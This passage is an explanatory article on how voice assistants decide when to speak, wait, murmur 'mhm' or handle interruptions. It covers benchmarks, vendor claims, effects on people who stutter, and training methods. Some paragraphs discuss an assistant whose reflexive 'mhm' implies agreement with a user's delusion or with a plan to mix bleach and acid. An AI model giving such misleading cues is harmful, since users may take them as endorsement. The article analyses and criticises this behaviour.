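Suppose the user says "the next one at" and stops. The predicted probabilities might total 45 percent for futures in which only the user continues and 5 percent for those in which only the listener speaks (these figures are also invented), so the assistant should wait. Ekstedt and Skantze scored the predictions between 50 and 150 milliseconds into the silence, long before a half-second timer would run out.

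Earlier versions of the method predicted each bin separately, which loses information. For example, a probability of one half in every bin could mean that one of the two people is about to talk at length but the network can't tell which, or that both will talk in short bursts. Giving a probability to each whole future distinguishes these cases. The change made almost no difference to telling pauses from turn ends, but it clearly improved the prediction of backchannels.

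The method also needs no hand-labeled training data, because the right answer for any moment in a recording is in the two seconds that follow. Ekstedt and Skantze used about 2,000 telephone calls.

The network learned something useful about telling pauses from changes of speaker, but it was far from reliable. Its headline score was 0.899, where 1 is perfect, but most of the silences in the test were pauses, so a program that always guessed "pause" would have scored 0.843. On changes of speaker alone, the network scored 0.510, a measure that combines the share of real changes it found with the share of its predicted changes that were real.

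Later versions of voice activity projection still perform well. It was the strongest of the 14 systems that Jiang and colleagues compared in 2026, detecting 84.5 percent of turn ends with a median delay of 368 milliseconds. No system could start speaking as early as the actors did without mistaking far too many pauses for turn ends. *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Turn-Taking in Social Robots* (2026) uses the same 256 possible futures in a version for robots.

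Using the method in an assistant assumes that the assistant should speak whenever a person would. The network predicts whether a human listener would take over in a conversation like those it learned from, and if so, the assistant talks. That is a reasonable guide to when a reply would sound natural, but people on the telephone often speak because they have a story of their own to tell, and an assistant usually doesn't have one.

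### Judging whether the user wants a reply

People also finish sentences that need no answer. They think aloud, read things out, or say something to another person in the room. A detector that scores only completeness will let the assistant answer all of it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiThink Turn*, describe a module for chained assistants that treats these as separate questions. Every 240 milliseconds it transcribes what the user has said so far and gives it one of six labels:

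- noise, or speech too distant to understand
- incomplete speech
- complete speech that doesn't ask for anything
- complete speech that asks for an answer or an action
- a backchannel from the user while the assistant is talking
- the beginning of a request that already justifies stopping the assistant, even though the user hasn't finished it

The module also takes into account whether the assistant is talking, because the same words can call for different actions. Without that information, the module let the assistant take over during 34 percent of pauses instead of 23 percent, and after only 78 percent of finished turns instead of 96 percent.

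Language models produced most of the labels. One model estimated how likely each transcript was to end where it did. That estimate determined the label in clear cases, and a larger model reviewed the doubtful ones. A language model then sorted the complete sentences into requests and other remarks. To prepare the module for live speech, Chen and colleagues also cut recordings off at random 240-millisecond boundaries, often in the middle of a word, and labelled the results incomplete. The training set had about 5.5 million samples in English and Chinese.

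The module still relies partly on silence. In a separate English test, it recognised 96 percent of incomplete utterances but only 88 percent of complete ones, so it leaned towards waiting. Many of the complete utterances it missed had little or no silence after the last word, and adding 0.3 seconds of silence corrected 61.5 percent of these mistakes. The module also doesn't use the earlier conversation, which Chen and colleagues leave for future work. If a user said six digits of a phone number, it would have trouble telling whether they had finished unless their voice made that clear.

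In the conversation about painkillers, such a module should handle the pause over the clock well. But "I can have six a day" is a complete statement with no request in it, so the module would probably label it as needing no reply. With a plain silence detector, the assistant might reply at that point and happen to correct the number. Better detection of when the user doesn't want an answer therefore makes the assistant more likely to stay quiet about the mistake.

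### Measuring both errors

The most widely used test of these abilities is Full-Duplex-Bench. Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, play recorded speech to a voice model, transcribe its output with exact times and score four abilities automatically:

- **Waiting through pauses.** The main measure is the *takeover rate*, the share of clips in which the model says anything more than a backchannel. Here a low rate is good. To count as a backchannel, an utterance has to be shorter than a second and contain fewer than two words.
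- **Replying after a finished turn.** Now a high takeover rate is good. The test also measures latency, the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply.
- **Giving backchannels.** The test compares the model's timing with the moments at which human listeners responded to the same recording. The resulting score runs from 0 for identical timing to 1 for timing with nothing in common.
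- **Responding when the user interrupts.** The test measures whether the model replies and how quickly, and another AI model, GPT-4o, grades the reply from 0 to 5.

The results for the first two abilities have to be read together. Chen and colleagues compared their module with several other systems, taking the figures for Moshi, Google's Gemini Live and the chained system Freeze-Omni from earlier papers. Those three results date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how Google's current models perform. DuplexCascade and X2-Turn are designs from 2026.

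| System | Takes over during a pause (lower is better) | Takes over after a finished turn (higher is better) | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98% | 94% | 0.27 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 56% | 34% | 0.95 s |
| Gemini Live | 28% | 66% | 1.30 s |
| DuplexCascade | 14% | 83% | 1.72 s |
| X2-Turn | 22% | 81% | 0.90 s |
| HiThink Turn | 23% | 96% | 0.63 s |

Moshi talked in nearly every clip, whether or not the user had finished, so the last two columns alone make it look like one of the best models when it isn't. Freeze-Omni took over more often during pauses than after finished turns, so its silence is not a sign of good judgement. A model that never spoke would get a perfect score in the first column.

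Even the better systems can't be ranked in a single order. DuplexCascade cuts in less often than HiThink Turn but takes over a second longer to reply, which might suit someone dictating a complaint and annoy someone asking for the time. Chen and colleagues also combine the rates into one average, which covers how systems handle interruptions and backchannels but leaves out latency. DuplexCascade scores 0.862 and X2-Turn 0.860, although DuplexCascade takes almost twice as long to answer. *FLEXI* (2025), another test of full-duplex conversation, found the same trade-off between taking turns promptly and waiting through pauses.

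Latency can also be misleading, because Lin and colleagues average it only over the clips in which the model replied. A model that answers the easy cases quickly and misses the hard ones therefore looks fast. The choice of clips also makes the test easier than real conversation. The natural pauses last between 0.4 and 1 second, so that part of the test excludes a user who needs two seconds to find a word. The finished turns come from exchanges in which the other person had replied within 0.4 seconds.

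### What companies report about their products

When OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to outside developers in September 2026, it reported that the language-learning company Speak had found almost 80 percent fewer interruptions than with earlier turn-based systems, because the tutor gave learners more time to think. Language learners pause a lot, so this is a demanding use, and the reduction would be a real benefit if it holds up. But OpenAI published the figure on the page that sells the model and did not explain there how Speak counted interruptions, how many learners took part or how often the older systems had interrupted. It also gave no figure for lag, which matters because a system can interrupt less just by waiting longer. In the invented example, raising the limit from 0.7 to 1.5 seconds cuts interruptions by 77 percent with no improvement in the detector.

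On the same page, OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than its earlier GPT-Realtime-2.1. It also mentions large gains in latency, so the model is less likely to be simply waiting longer. But a single number for the whole test has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' average.

Alibaba's newest voice model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, came out on November 30, 2026. 凤凰网's news report *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026) gives its takeover rate at smooth changes of turn as 99.16 percent. The model also kept talking through 96.94 percent of users' backchannels and averaged 83.65 over ten full-duplex abilities. These are Alibaba's own results. The takeover rate is higher than any in the table, but a model that always talked would reach 100 percent, and the report has no matching figure for pauses, so the rate doesn't show whether the model can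 tell a pause from the end of a turn. Some of the ten abilities are probably a good deal weaker than the two the report singles out, since the average is only 83.65.

### Who gets cut off

People differ greatly in how long they pause, and averages over all users hide this. Suppose a second user pauses twice as often as the one in the invented example, and each pause is twice as likely to outlast the limit. With a limit of 0.7 seconds, the assistant interrupts 83 percent of this person's turns, compared with 34 percent of the first user's. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, it still interrupts 28 percent. The chance of an interruption adds up over the pauses in a long sentence, so a moderate difference in how people speak can determine whether the assistant is usable for them.

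The best evidence comes from people who stutter, roughly 1 percent of the population. A stutter can include repeated sounds and words, and silent blocks, in which the speaker knows the word but can't get it out. Lea, Huang and colleagues (*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, 2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter in the United States and found that voice systems frequently cut them off. The researchers, who all worked at Apple, then recorded 91 people who stutter speaking commands and dictation, and ran the recordings through a consumer speech recognition system. The system worked reasonably well for some people with a mild stutter, but it could cut off more than 20 percent of utterances from people with a moderate or severe one.

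Lea and colleagues trace this to companies tuning their detectors largely on speech from people who don't stutter, and tuning them to reply as fast as possible. They tried three fairly small changes, including one to the detector's settings, which together reduced cut-offs by 79.1 percent for a group with moderate to severe stuttering. That is about the same improvement as Speak reported three years later, and it didn't require a full-duplex model. The two figures have different starting points, so we can't use them to judge which approach is better. They do suggest that much of the problem came from the choice of whose speech to tune for.

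More sophisticated detectors won't necessarily close the gap. Lea and colleagues point out that the system may be unable to decipher a half-repeated word, so a detector that relies on wording loses its best clue for the people who need it most. Aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, could cause two kinds of error. Someone with aphasia may stop for a long time in the middle of a sentence, which leads the assistant to interrupt. They may also finish with a phrase that never becomes grammatical, which leaves the assistant waiting for more. Lea and colleagues mention aphasia as another barrier to using voice systems, but they recruited only people who stutter.

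Age and illness also affect how long an assistant should wait. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that people with dementia spoke more slowly, and recommends waiting longer before treating their turns as over, partly so that they feel less pressure to answer fast. The researchers had to leave two participants with dementia out of the accuracy results because they had so much difficulty with the phrase that wakes the device. Such exclusions can make studies understate the problem, because they remove data from the people the technology serves worst.

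AI systems also time their turns less well with some accents than others. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026) scored turn-taking by how well its timing suited what the speaker was trying to do. Humans scored between 0.84 and 0.87 whatever the speaker's gender, age or first-language region. The best AI system scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans, and its scores differed by 0.05 between age groups and 0.02 between men and women. If people can time their replies equally well for both accents, the speech must contain the information needed, and the system isn't using it. Indian English is a first language for some of its speakers, so the result doesn't directly measure how systems treat language learners, who also have to search for words as they speak.

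### Can one default be fair?

A single time limit produces very different error rates for different users. A short limit suits most people and spares everyone a longer wait on every turn, but an interruption can do more harm than a delay. The longer limit delays each reply to a fluent speaker by most of a second, while under the short one a person who stutters may lose the whole request and have to produce the difficult word again. When the earlier calculation is repeated for the user with more and longer pauses, the 1.5-second limit saves time if each interruption wastes more than about 1.4 seconds, instead of three.

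This favours waiting by default, at least when a detector can't tell whether the user has finished. It doesn't justify making the assistant slow for everyone, because an assistant whose detector uses wording and intonation can still answer a clear question quickly and wait longer after half-finished sentences and broken words. Cutting in is also a nuisance rather than a failure if the assistant stops as soon as the user carries on and remembers the first half of the sentence.

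An assistant could learn each user's habits and adjust to them. *Real-TurnTurk* (2026), a collection of Turkish conversations for training turn-taking models, notes that some people speak quickly with hardly a pause, while others need longer to form a thought and don't intend to give up the floor. But the assistant would have to make mistakes before it could learn from them, so a new user with a severe stutter would have the worst experience at the start, when people decide whether to keep using a product. It could also learn the wrong thing from someone who has started to rush or to fill every pause with "um" to avoid losing the floor.

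People's habits also change. In Lea and colleagues' survey, about two thirds of participants said their speech changes from day to day, and more than half said it changes within a day. An assistant that relied on last week's average pause would respond too slowly on a good morning and too soon by the evening. On a shared speaker, it would also have to recognise who is talking. A stored record of how long someone pauses can be sensitive too, since it might reveal a stutter or hint at early dementia to a company the user never told.

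A setting the user chooses avoids most of the difficulty of telling a pause from the end of a turn, if the user knows it exists. The most dependable option is to let the user mark the end of the turn by hand. Apple's phones have long let people hold down a button while they speak to the assistant, and the developer documentation for Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Audio real-time voice model* lists a manual mode alongside detection by silence and by meaning. With a button, users can pause for as long as they like, and the reply can start as soon as they let go. But holding a button takes a free hand, which rules it out for some people with motor disabilities and for anyone who is driving or kneading dough.

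## Showing attention and being talked over

A user who talks for two minutes without being interrupted may still wonder whether the assistant is listening. People reassure each other with short responses such as "mhm", which the linguist Victor Yngve named "backchannels" in 1970.

Listeners use backchannels for at least two purposes. In *Between and Within Alternative Sequential Treatments of Continuers and Assessments* (1986), Charles Goodwin examined a conversation in which Nancy says "uh huh" at one point and "oh wow" at another while Hyla talks at length. Goodwin called the "uh huh" a *continuer* because it shows Nancy realises that Hyla has more to say. The "oh wow" is an *assessment*, which treats what Hyla has just said as remarkable. A listener who has stopped paying attention can say "uh huh" almost anywhere without being noticed, but a misplaced "oh wow" reveals that they weren't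 following.

### How listeners affect a story

Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000), in *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, tested what happens to a speaker whose listener isn't following. They similarly distinguished *generic* responses, such as a nod or "mhm", from *specific* ones, such as a wince that fits the story at that moment. They paired students who had never met and had one tell the other about a close call.

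In the first experiment, ten of the 39 listeners had to work out how many days were left until Christmas while the other person told a story. In the first minute, attentive listeners gave about 13 generic responses and 4 specific ones, or one response every three and a half seconds. Distracted listeners gave 6 generic responses and almost no specific ones. Raters who couldn't see the listener scored the storytelling 3.1 out of 5 on average when the listener was attentive and 2.15 when the listener was distracted, although other raters found the plots equally promising.

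The narrators knew about the counting, so they may have stopped trying. To rule this out, Bavelas and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 24 pairs, in which the narrator didn't know the listener's task. Half of the listeners pressed a hidden button whenever they heard a word beginning with "t", which made them concentrate hard on the words rather than the story. They still gave generic responses at 80 percent of the normal rate, but specific responses fell from 2.2 a minute to fewer than one every ten minutes. Their narrators tended to tell the endings badly. One skilled storyteller described running from a falling tree that clipped his foot, got a slight nod and a smile, and began to ramble, saying "I don't know how exciting that is". Others stopped abruptly or insisted that their experience had been dangerous.

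Because the researchers assigned the tasks at random, the distraction very probably caused the worse storytelling, but it is less certain that the missing responses were the reason. A dull story also draws fewer responses, and Bavelas and colleagues had no statistical method for separating this from the effect of fewer responses on the story. The students could also see each other, so many of their responses were silent, whereas a voice assistant can respond only with sound.

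### What an assistant's "mhm" implies

According to OpenAI, GPT-Live's "mhmm" and "got it" let users know that it is following along. One objection is that a well-timed murmur implies understanding but is poor evidence of it. A system can learn from sound alone when listeners tend to murmur, as Ekstedt and Skantze's prediction network did, and the students who were counting words kept murmuring without following the story. Users may also take a murmur for agreement, as foreigners doing business in Japan sometimes do with "hai", which can mean "I've understood" as well as "yes".

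The best reply is that an assistant claims much less than this when it says "mhm". It is only telling the user that the connection is working and they can go on. That is true, and it is useful to someone whose phone is in a pocket and who can't see whether the app has crashed. People also say "mhm" to things they are about to dispute, and nobody considers that lying.

Suppose a user explains that a television newsreader has been sending them coded messages. If "mhm" only means that the assistant is listening, it does no harm. A psychiatrist would probably murmur too, to keep the patient talking. But the patient expects the psychiatrist to ask questions afterwards, and an assistant may have none. "Yeah" and "right" are riskier than "mhm" because people also use them to agree. "Oh wow" is worse because it implies that the newsreader really sent the messages. If specific responses help people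 tell a story well, a sympathetic gasp could even help the user describe the delusion more vividly.

Silence might also lead a user with a delusion to argue for it harder, as some narrators with unresponsive listeners started justifying their stories. This is a guess, since those narrators were students describing ordinary near misses. A few plain murmurs, followed by an honest reply once the user has finished, are probably the least bad option. OpenAI lists psychosis and mania among the areas it tested before releasing GPT-Live, but its announcement gives no separate result for murmurs.

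The reply is less convincing when the user describes a risky plan. Suppose a user says, "I've put bleach down the toilet, and in ten minutes I'll add the limescale remover." Many limescale removers are acids, which release chlorine gas when they mix with bleach. A friend who knew this would object at once, so a user who hears "mhm" can reasonably conclude that the assistant sees nothing wrong. The "mhm" is misleading even if the developer only intended it to mean "go on". Silence would be better, and a doubtful "hmm?" better still, because it lets the user keep talking but gives them a reason to reconsider. A plain warning may be safer than either.

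In GPT-Live, the fast voice model produces the "mhm", so it also has to detect when one would be dangerous and hold it back. A developer could at least have it stop murmuring while it waits for the stronger model to check something.

How much an "mhm" reassures people also depends on what else the listener might have said. A friend's "mhm" is mildly reassuring because the friend would have said "hmm?" to something odd. If an assistant never expresses doubt this way, its "mhm" is no evidence that what the user said made sense, even if the user hears it as they would a friend's.

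### How often voice models murmur

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a test published in October, measured this among other things. It divides a voice model's part in a conversation into eight actions and tests them in 24 kinds of situation. The 4,691 clips total about 12 hours of casual conversation, meetings, customer service and interviews. Slightly more than half come from recordings of real people. The researchers wrote the rest with GPT-5.4 and voiced them synthetically. Twenty students checked a tenth of the clips, and most raters agreed with the assigned action in 98 percent of those.

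Each test has two stages. The first checks whether the model immediately does the right thing, such as falling silent. If it does, the second checks its *follow-through*, or whether its later behaviour fits what it did. A model that waits through a pause but then answers as if the user had said nothing afterwards would pass the first stage and fail the second. Timing rules decide most of the first stage, and GPT-5.4 judges most of the second.

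Dong and colleagues tested four of the actions by playing recordings to 14 models. Three of the others require the user to make a sound while the model is talking, so GPT-5.4 followed what the model was saying and chose when to play a prerecorded cue. Only ten models had interfaces that allowed these live tests. The table gives medians across the models, calculated from Dong and colleagues' figures.

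| Action | What the model should do | Success at once | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Stay quiet while the user talks or pauses | 94% | 59% |
| Backchannel | Murmur agreement or doubt without taking the floor | 1% | Too few cases |
| Take Turn | Start a reply within a set time | 33% | 25% |
| Ignore | Stay quiet when someone makes an unrelated remark during the user's turn | 75% | 82% |
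| Stop | Stop talking when the user interrupts | 99% | 99% |
| Hold Floor | Keep talking when the user only murmurs, or when an unrelated remark overlaps | 74% | 50% |
| Recover | Resume after an interruption and adjust to it | 55% | 58% |

The eighth action, Interrupt, means breaking in to help or warn the user, and few of the models did so usefully.

The models were far better at keeping quiet than at showing that they were listening. Twelve of the 14 gave a suitable backchannel in fewer than 4 percent of the clips in which a human listener had given one. This is less serious than it looks, because backchannels are optional and a good listener may skip several chances to give one. Doubtful backchannels, such as "hmm?", were even rarer than approving ones. Thirteen models produced them in at most 2 percent of the clips that called for one, so with most of these models a user can't assume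 that nothing is wrong just because the model hasn't said "hmm?"

The exception was Raon-SpeechChat, which was trained specifically to give backchannels and succeeded in 31 percent of the clips. Its later speech clearly fit the backchannel in only 43.5 percent of those cases. In the rest, what it said next didn't clearly fit, or it said nothing more, which Dong and colleagues also count as a failure. This supports the worry that a model's "mhm" can be well timed without reflecting much understanding. Raon-SpeechChat also talked during the user's turn more than most models did, and waited successfully in only 52 percent of clips.

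The median of 94 percent for waiting somewhat overstates the models' skill. A model only has to stay quiet during the user's pause, which lasts between 0.2 and 1 second, so a slow model can pass without recognising that the user is still thinking. The four commercial models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba, almost never replied within half a second when the test required it, but with a three-second limit they replied in time in 76 to 98 percent of clips. Their slowness may therefore explain some of their success at waiting.

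### Reactions to GPT-Live's murmurs

GPT-Live wasn't among the 14 models, and it seems to murmur much more. In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*, Becca Caddy reports hearing more than 100 filler words and noises in about 20 minutes. One voice, Maple, said "hmmm" 20 times in five minutes, and at first Caddy thought the software was broken. A calmer voice, Arbor, made fewer noises but paused in odd places. Caddy never came to like the fillers, but she found herself talking more naturally and openly as the conversations went on.

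Caddy objects that ChatGPT doesn't need to say "hmm" to gather its thoughts. This is mostly right, and if the answer is ready, a "hmm" fakes hesitation. But when the voice model has passed a question to the stronger model, the user does have to wait, and a "hmm" can signal that.

Other early reactions were warmer. According to AInauten's *I tested ChatGPT's Live Voice upgrade, and it almost felt human*, a short summary of another review, small listening cues made the conversation feel more natural. Neither account shows how most people feel. Caddy was listening for things to dislike, and her count mixes backchannels with noises that ChatGPT made during its own turns. People who barely notice backchannels also have little reason to write about them.

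OpenAI's own comparisons also don't show whether people like the murmurs. People strongly preferred GPT-Live to the older voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes, but GPT-Live also waits better and gives smarter answers. To find out, researchers would have to let people try the same model with the murmurs on and off.

### When the user talks over the assistant

An assistant also has to interpret the sounds users make while it is talking. "Mhm" usually means that it should carry on, "no, the other account" is a correction, "stop" is a command, and "Marcus, can you get the door?" is meant for someone else. Engineers have worked on this for decades. *Employing Voice Back Channels to Facilitate Audio Document Retrieval* (Schmandt, 1988) describes an MIT interface that played audio and used the listener's murmurs to control the flow. It distinguished between the murmurs by their length,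 rhythm and melody, without recognising any words.

Current models nearly always stop when the user interrupts, but Dong and colleagues set no deadline for stopping. GPT-Realtime-2.1 typically took 1.6 seconds to stop talking and Raon-SpeechChat took 5.2, by which time many users would have finished the interruption. The models also distinguished murmurs from interruptions fairly well, and kept talking through about 90 percent of murmurs that only meant "go on".

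The models did much worse when a user's murmur was a hint to change the explanation. A user who says "Yeah. Yeah." has probably got the point, while one who says an uncertain "Hmm?" probably hasn't. The models rightly kept talking in 85 percent of the clips that called for a shorter explanation and 89 percent of those that called for a simpler one. But when they kept talking, they shortened the explanation only 4.5 percent of the time and simplified it only 5.7 percent of the time. Some of the hints were ambiguous, since the students didn't endorse these labels in about a fifth to a quarter of their individual ratings, but that is far too little disagreement to explain a failure rate of about 95 percent.

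The better models can adjust when the user interrupts outright. After remarks such as "I get it, just the takeaway", Grok Voice and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime gave a suitably brief reply in more than 80 percent of cases where they resumed in time. Dong and colleagues suggest that an interruption calls for a new answer, which is close to the question-answering that models are trained to do, whereas a murmur requires the model to change an answer it is already giving. For now, users who want a shorter explanation should probably ask for one in words.

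Models are also poor at identifying who a remark is for. GPT-Realtime-2.1 kept talking through 94 percent of ordinary murmurs but only 3 percent of remarks the user made to someone else. Stopping isn't obviously wrong here, since a person would often pause too if the listener turned away to talk to someone. Letting the remark affect the answer is a clearer mistake. In one clip, a user describing a sofa breaks off to ask Nadia to hold a water bottle. The commercial models often kept quiet during asides like this, but in 39 to 57 percent of those cases the aside then influenced their reply, or GPT-5.4 couldn't rule out that it had.

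Voice models also tend to mistake a second speaker for the first one changing their mind. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one person asking, "Should we order the new pasta?" and another answering, "No, let's just get the usual." Five existing models, including one from OpenAI, handled such interruptions as intended in only 19 to 24 percent of tests. When the researchers told one of these models that several people were in the room and whether to take account of the second speaker, its score rose from 24 to 37 percent, but its answers didn't become more helpful.

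Training the same model on examples of interruptions raised its score to over 80 percent, but at first it relied on wording that suggested an interruption. As a result, when one person spoke both parts, it still responded as if there were two people 67 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues added recordings in which a single voice spoke the same words, so the model had to detect a change of voice, and this error fell to 16 percent. In 100 recordings of real speech, the trained model handled 60 percent of interruptions as intended, up from 17 percent before training.

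The model should ignore all the unrelated remarks in Dong and colleagues' test. Lee and colleagues also include remarks that it should use, such as corrections. An assistant needs to handle both kinds. If a user is planning to take six tablets a day and somebody calls from the kitchen, "The box says three!", the assistant should take notice even though the remark wasn't addressed to it.

### Picking up the thread

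Once an assistant has stopped, it has to decide what to say next. The commercial models in Dong and colleagues' test resumed in time after 78 to 97 percent of interruptions, and usually adjusted correctly. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder task, in which the assistant takes the user through a fixed procedure, such as an insurance claim. Its 45 generated conversations contain 428 interruptions, in which users add a detail, lose patience, correct something they said earlier, change the subject, object to a request or just murmur.

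Each model received the conversation up to the interruption and produced the next reply. An AI judge decided whether this reply advanced the procedure better than one from an older model, GPT-4o Audio. A separate check assessed how well the model recovered, such as whether it accepted a correction and then returned to the right step. In one example, a user corrects an email address that the assistant is reading back. In the poor reply, the assistant accepts the correction but does not return to its task of sending a summary to that address.

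Tang and colleagues tested 27 models and settings. GPT Realtime 2 was the best at advancing the procedure, beating the older model 73 percent of the time, but it recovered properly from only 62 percent of interruptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best recovery rate, at 70 percent, and beat the older model 59 percent of the time. Most models got worse at advancing the procedure as conversations grew longer.

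When a user murmurs to show attention, the assistant should continue its sentence. In one conversation, the user says "mm-hm" just after the assistant says "Back", and the assistant should go on with "to your registration". OpenAI's models continued correctly after only 7 to 31 percent of murmurs. Otherwise, they tended to start the sentence again or thank the user for following along. Google's Gemini 2.5 models continued correctly after 62 to 68 percent of murmurs, but its newer Gemini 3 models did so after only 13 to 32 percent.

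These figures probably exaggerate the problem in practice, because the test assumes that the murmur has already made the assistant stop. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that many models would have kept talking. The weakness matters more when a simple detector stops the assistant at any sound. Tang and colleagues also used only synthetic conversations in English, and only 25 of the interruptions were corrections. Their AI judge seems reasonably reliable, since it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

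An assistant also has to know how much the user heard so that it can resume in the right place. Some voice systems generate words faster than they play them, so their transcript can run ahead of the sound. Dong and colleagues had to correct for this in their live tests. Suppose the assistant tells the user with the painkillers, "You can take one now, but no more than three a day." The user says "great" after "now", and the assistant stops. If it assumes the user heard the whole sentence, it will move on, and the user will never hear the limit.

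## How models are trained to time their speech

A full-duplex model can speak at any moment, but it must be trained to choose good moments. Developers usually begin by training it to imitate recordings of people talking. Some then correct its timing, either by showing it a better and a worse version of the same reply or by scoring replies it produces. OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained GPT-Live's timing, so most of the evidence comes from open models such as Moshi.

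### Imitating recorded conversations

Imitation needs recordings with the two speakers on separate channels. The model plays one speaker. At each step, it takes in what both people have done so far and predicts what its own speaker will do in the next fraction of a second. Training raises the probability the model gives to what that speaker actually did. In Moshi and similar models, the prediction includes a text token, which is either part of a word or *padding*, a filler for frames in which no new word begins. A long run of padding usually means silence. As with voice activity projection, nobody has to label the pauses and turn endings by hand.

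One weakness is that the important decisions are rare. Moshi runs at 12.5 frames a second, so a minute of conversation has 750 frames. If the speakers change ten times in that minute, the speaker the model plays starts a turn in only five of them. The usual measure of error adds up the mistakes over all 750 frames, so a model can score well while handling those five badly.

Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* that bad timing may also arise because the model faces different conditions in training and in use. In training, the model always continues from what a real person has just done, whereas in use it continues from its own behaviour. If it starts talking a second too soon, the recordings may rarely contain a similar situation, so it has had little training in recovering from the mistake.

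Imitation can also teach habits that suit two people chatting but not an assistant. In *Full-Duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion*, Chen, Ku and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with Diffuplex, a model NVIDIA announced in October. Diffuplex handles timing and wording separately. Every 80 milliseconds, it chooses whether to listen, start speaking, keep speaking or stop. When it starts speaking, a diffusion process drafts a block of 256 tokens at once and refines them together, instead of writing them one after another. The researchers trained the timing decisions by imitation, with extra weight on the rare starts and stops. They trained one version with the Fisher corpus, a large collection of telephone conversations between randomly paired people, and one without it.

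With Fisher, Diffuplex replied after 0.40 seconds instead of 0.54, and after an interruption it replied in 0.24 seconds instead of 0.69. But its takeover rate rose from 38 to 68 percent during synthetic pauses and from 43 to 67 percent during natural ones. In one test it also replied to slightly fewer finished turns, 93 percent instead of 100, so Fisher didn't simply make it more likely to speak in every situation. For most assistants this seems a poor tradeoff, because the user gets each reply about a seventh of a second sooner but is interrupted during many more pauses.

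The researchers think fast-paced calls teach a model to react to silence itself, while a model trained without them waits until the user's words indicate that they have finished. They point out that Moshi and another open model, PersonaPlex, were also trained on Fisher-style calls and also tend to talk during pauses. This explanation fits the figures, but the comparison doesn't directly show which cues each version relied on.

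Recorded conversation can also make a model slower. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, trained one version of a voice model with dialogues reconstructed from human conversations and one without. On Fisher calls held back for testing, the version trained with the dialogues missed the human's starting time by 1.14 seconds on average, compared with 0.98 for the other. In a test with hesitant speakers, it took 14.2 seconds to reply, compared with 7.3, but interrupted less. Developers who rely on imitation therefore have little control over which habits a model learns from the same kind of recording.

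### Learning from a better and a worse reply

Imitation shows a model only what to do. Preference training also shows it what to avoid, by pairing a bad reply with a better one to the same conversation. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, built more than 150,000 such pairs from real conversations with Moshi:

1. They let a large number of people talk freely to Moshi, transcribed the conversations with the time of each word, and deleted the users' audio for privacy.
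2. A language model, Mistral Large 2, rated Moshi's replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, safety, accuracy, obedience to instructions and tone, and for whether Moshi had interrupted the user or failed to answer. Language models are unreliable judges of timestamps, so a program also searched for timing errors.
3. Each reply with a low rating became the rejected half of a pair. If Moshi had cut the user off, the preferred half was the same reply moved to after the user had finished, unless its content also needed fixing. If Moshi had stayed silent or said something wrong, Mistral wrote a better reply.
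4. A speech generator recreated the users' words in a synthetic voice, at their original times, and spoke the new replies in Moshi's voice.

Timing was the only problem in about 57 percent of the pairs. In most of these, Moshi had failed to answer in time, and it had cut the user off in only 18 percent.

The training method was a form of direct preference optimization, which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For a reply y to a given conversation, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to the reply's text, π₀(y) the probability that the frozen copy gives to it, and |y| its length in tokens. The change per token is then

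c(y) = log(π(y) / π₀(y)) / |y|

and training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [c(preferred) − c(rejected)])

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains more probability than the rejected one. Wu and colleagues counted only the text tokens, which include padding, so the method can change when the model talks as well as what it says. When they also counted the audio tokens, the model answered fewer factual questions correctly.

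After training on the final set of 93,490 pairs, Moshi's average score on three sets of factual questions rose from 36.1 to 39.2 percent, and its average on two safety tests from 70.9 to 77.8. It also became much more talkative, producing 51 words before a long run of padding, compared with about 21 before training. Pairs that teach a model to answer sooner can evidently also teach it to talk for longer. A version trained only on pairs that penalized silence produced 88 words, while one trained only on pairs that penalized cutting in produced 26. The researchers therefore reduced the share of silence pairs in the final set.

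Speakers talked with the old and new versions of Moshi in conversations lasting from 30 seconds to a little over two minutes, and other people rated the transcripts. The new version did better on coherence, engagement and relevance in the shortest conversations. In longer ones, it remained more engaging, but the other results were mixed. Raters who read a transcript can't hear an awkward silence, and the automatic tests measured answers, safety and length. The study is therefore much better evidence that preference training improved the content of Moshi's speech than that it improved the timing.

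### Scoring the model's own replies

Wu and colleagues finalized their pairs before training, so the pairs couldn't correct bad habits the model developed during training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new replies throughout training, and a *reward function* scores them. Ohashi and colleagues, two of them at Kyutai, which made Moshi, used this method to train the four abilities that Full-Duplex-Bench tests.

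Training first required short clips that each called for one ability. A speech detector marked when each person was talking in two collections of recordings, Fisher and Seamless Interaction. Seamless Interaction contains about 4,000 hours of conversation, some improvised by actors. A program joined bursts of speech from the same person into utterances and then searched for four patterns. It extracted up to 2,000 clips of each kind from Seamless Interaction, according to *moshika-rl-seamless*, Kyutai's page for one of the trained models. In training, one person's channel serves as the user and the model takes the other person's place.

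| Type of clip | What the people did | What earns the model a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | One person paused and went on, and the other said nothing | Producing no stretch of speech above a set length |
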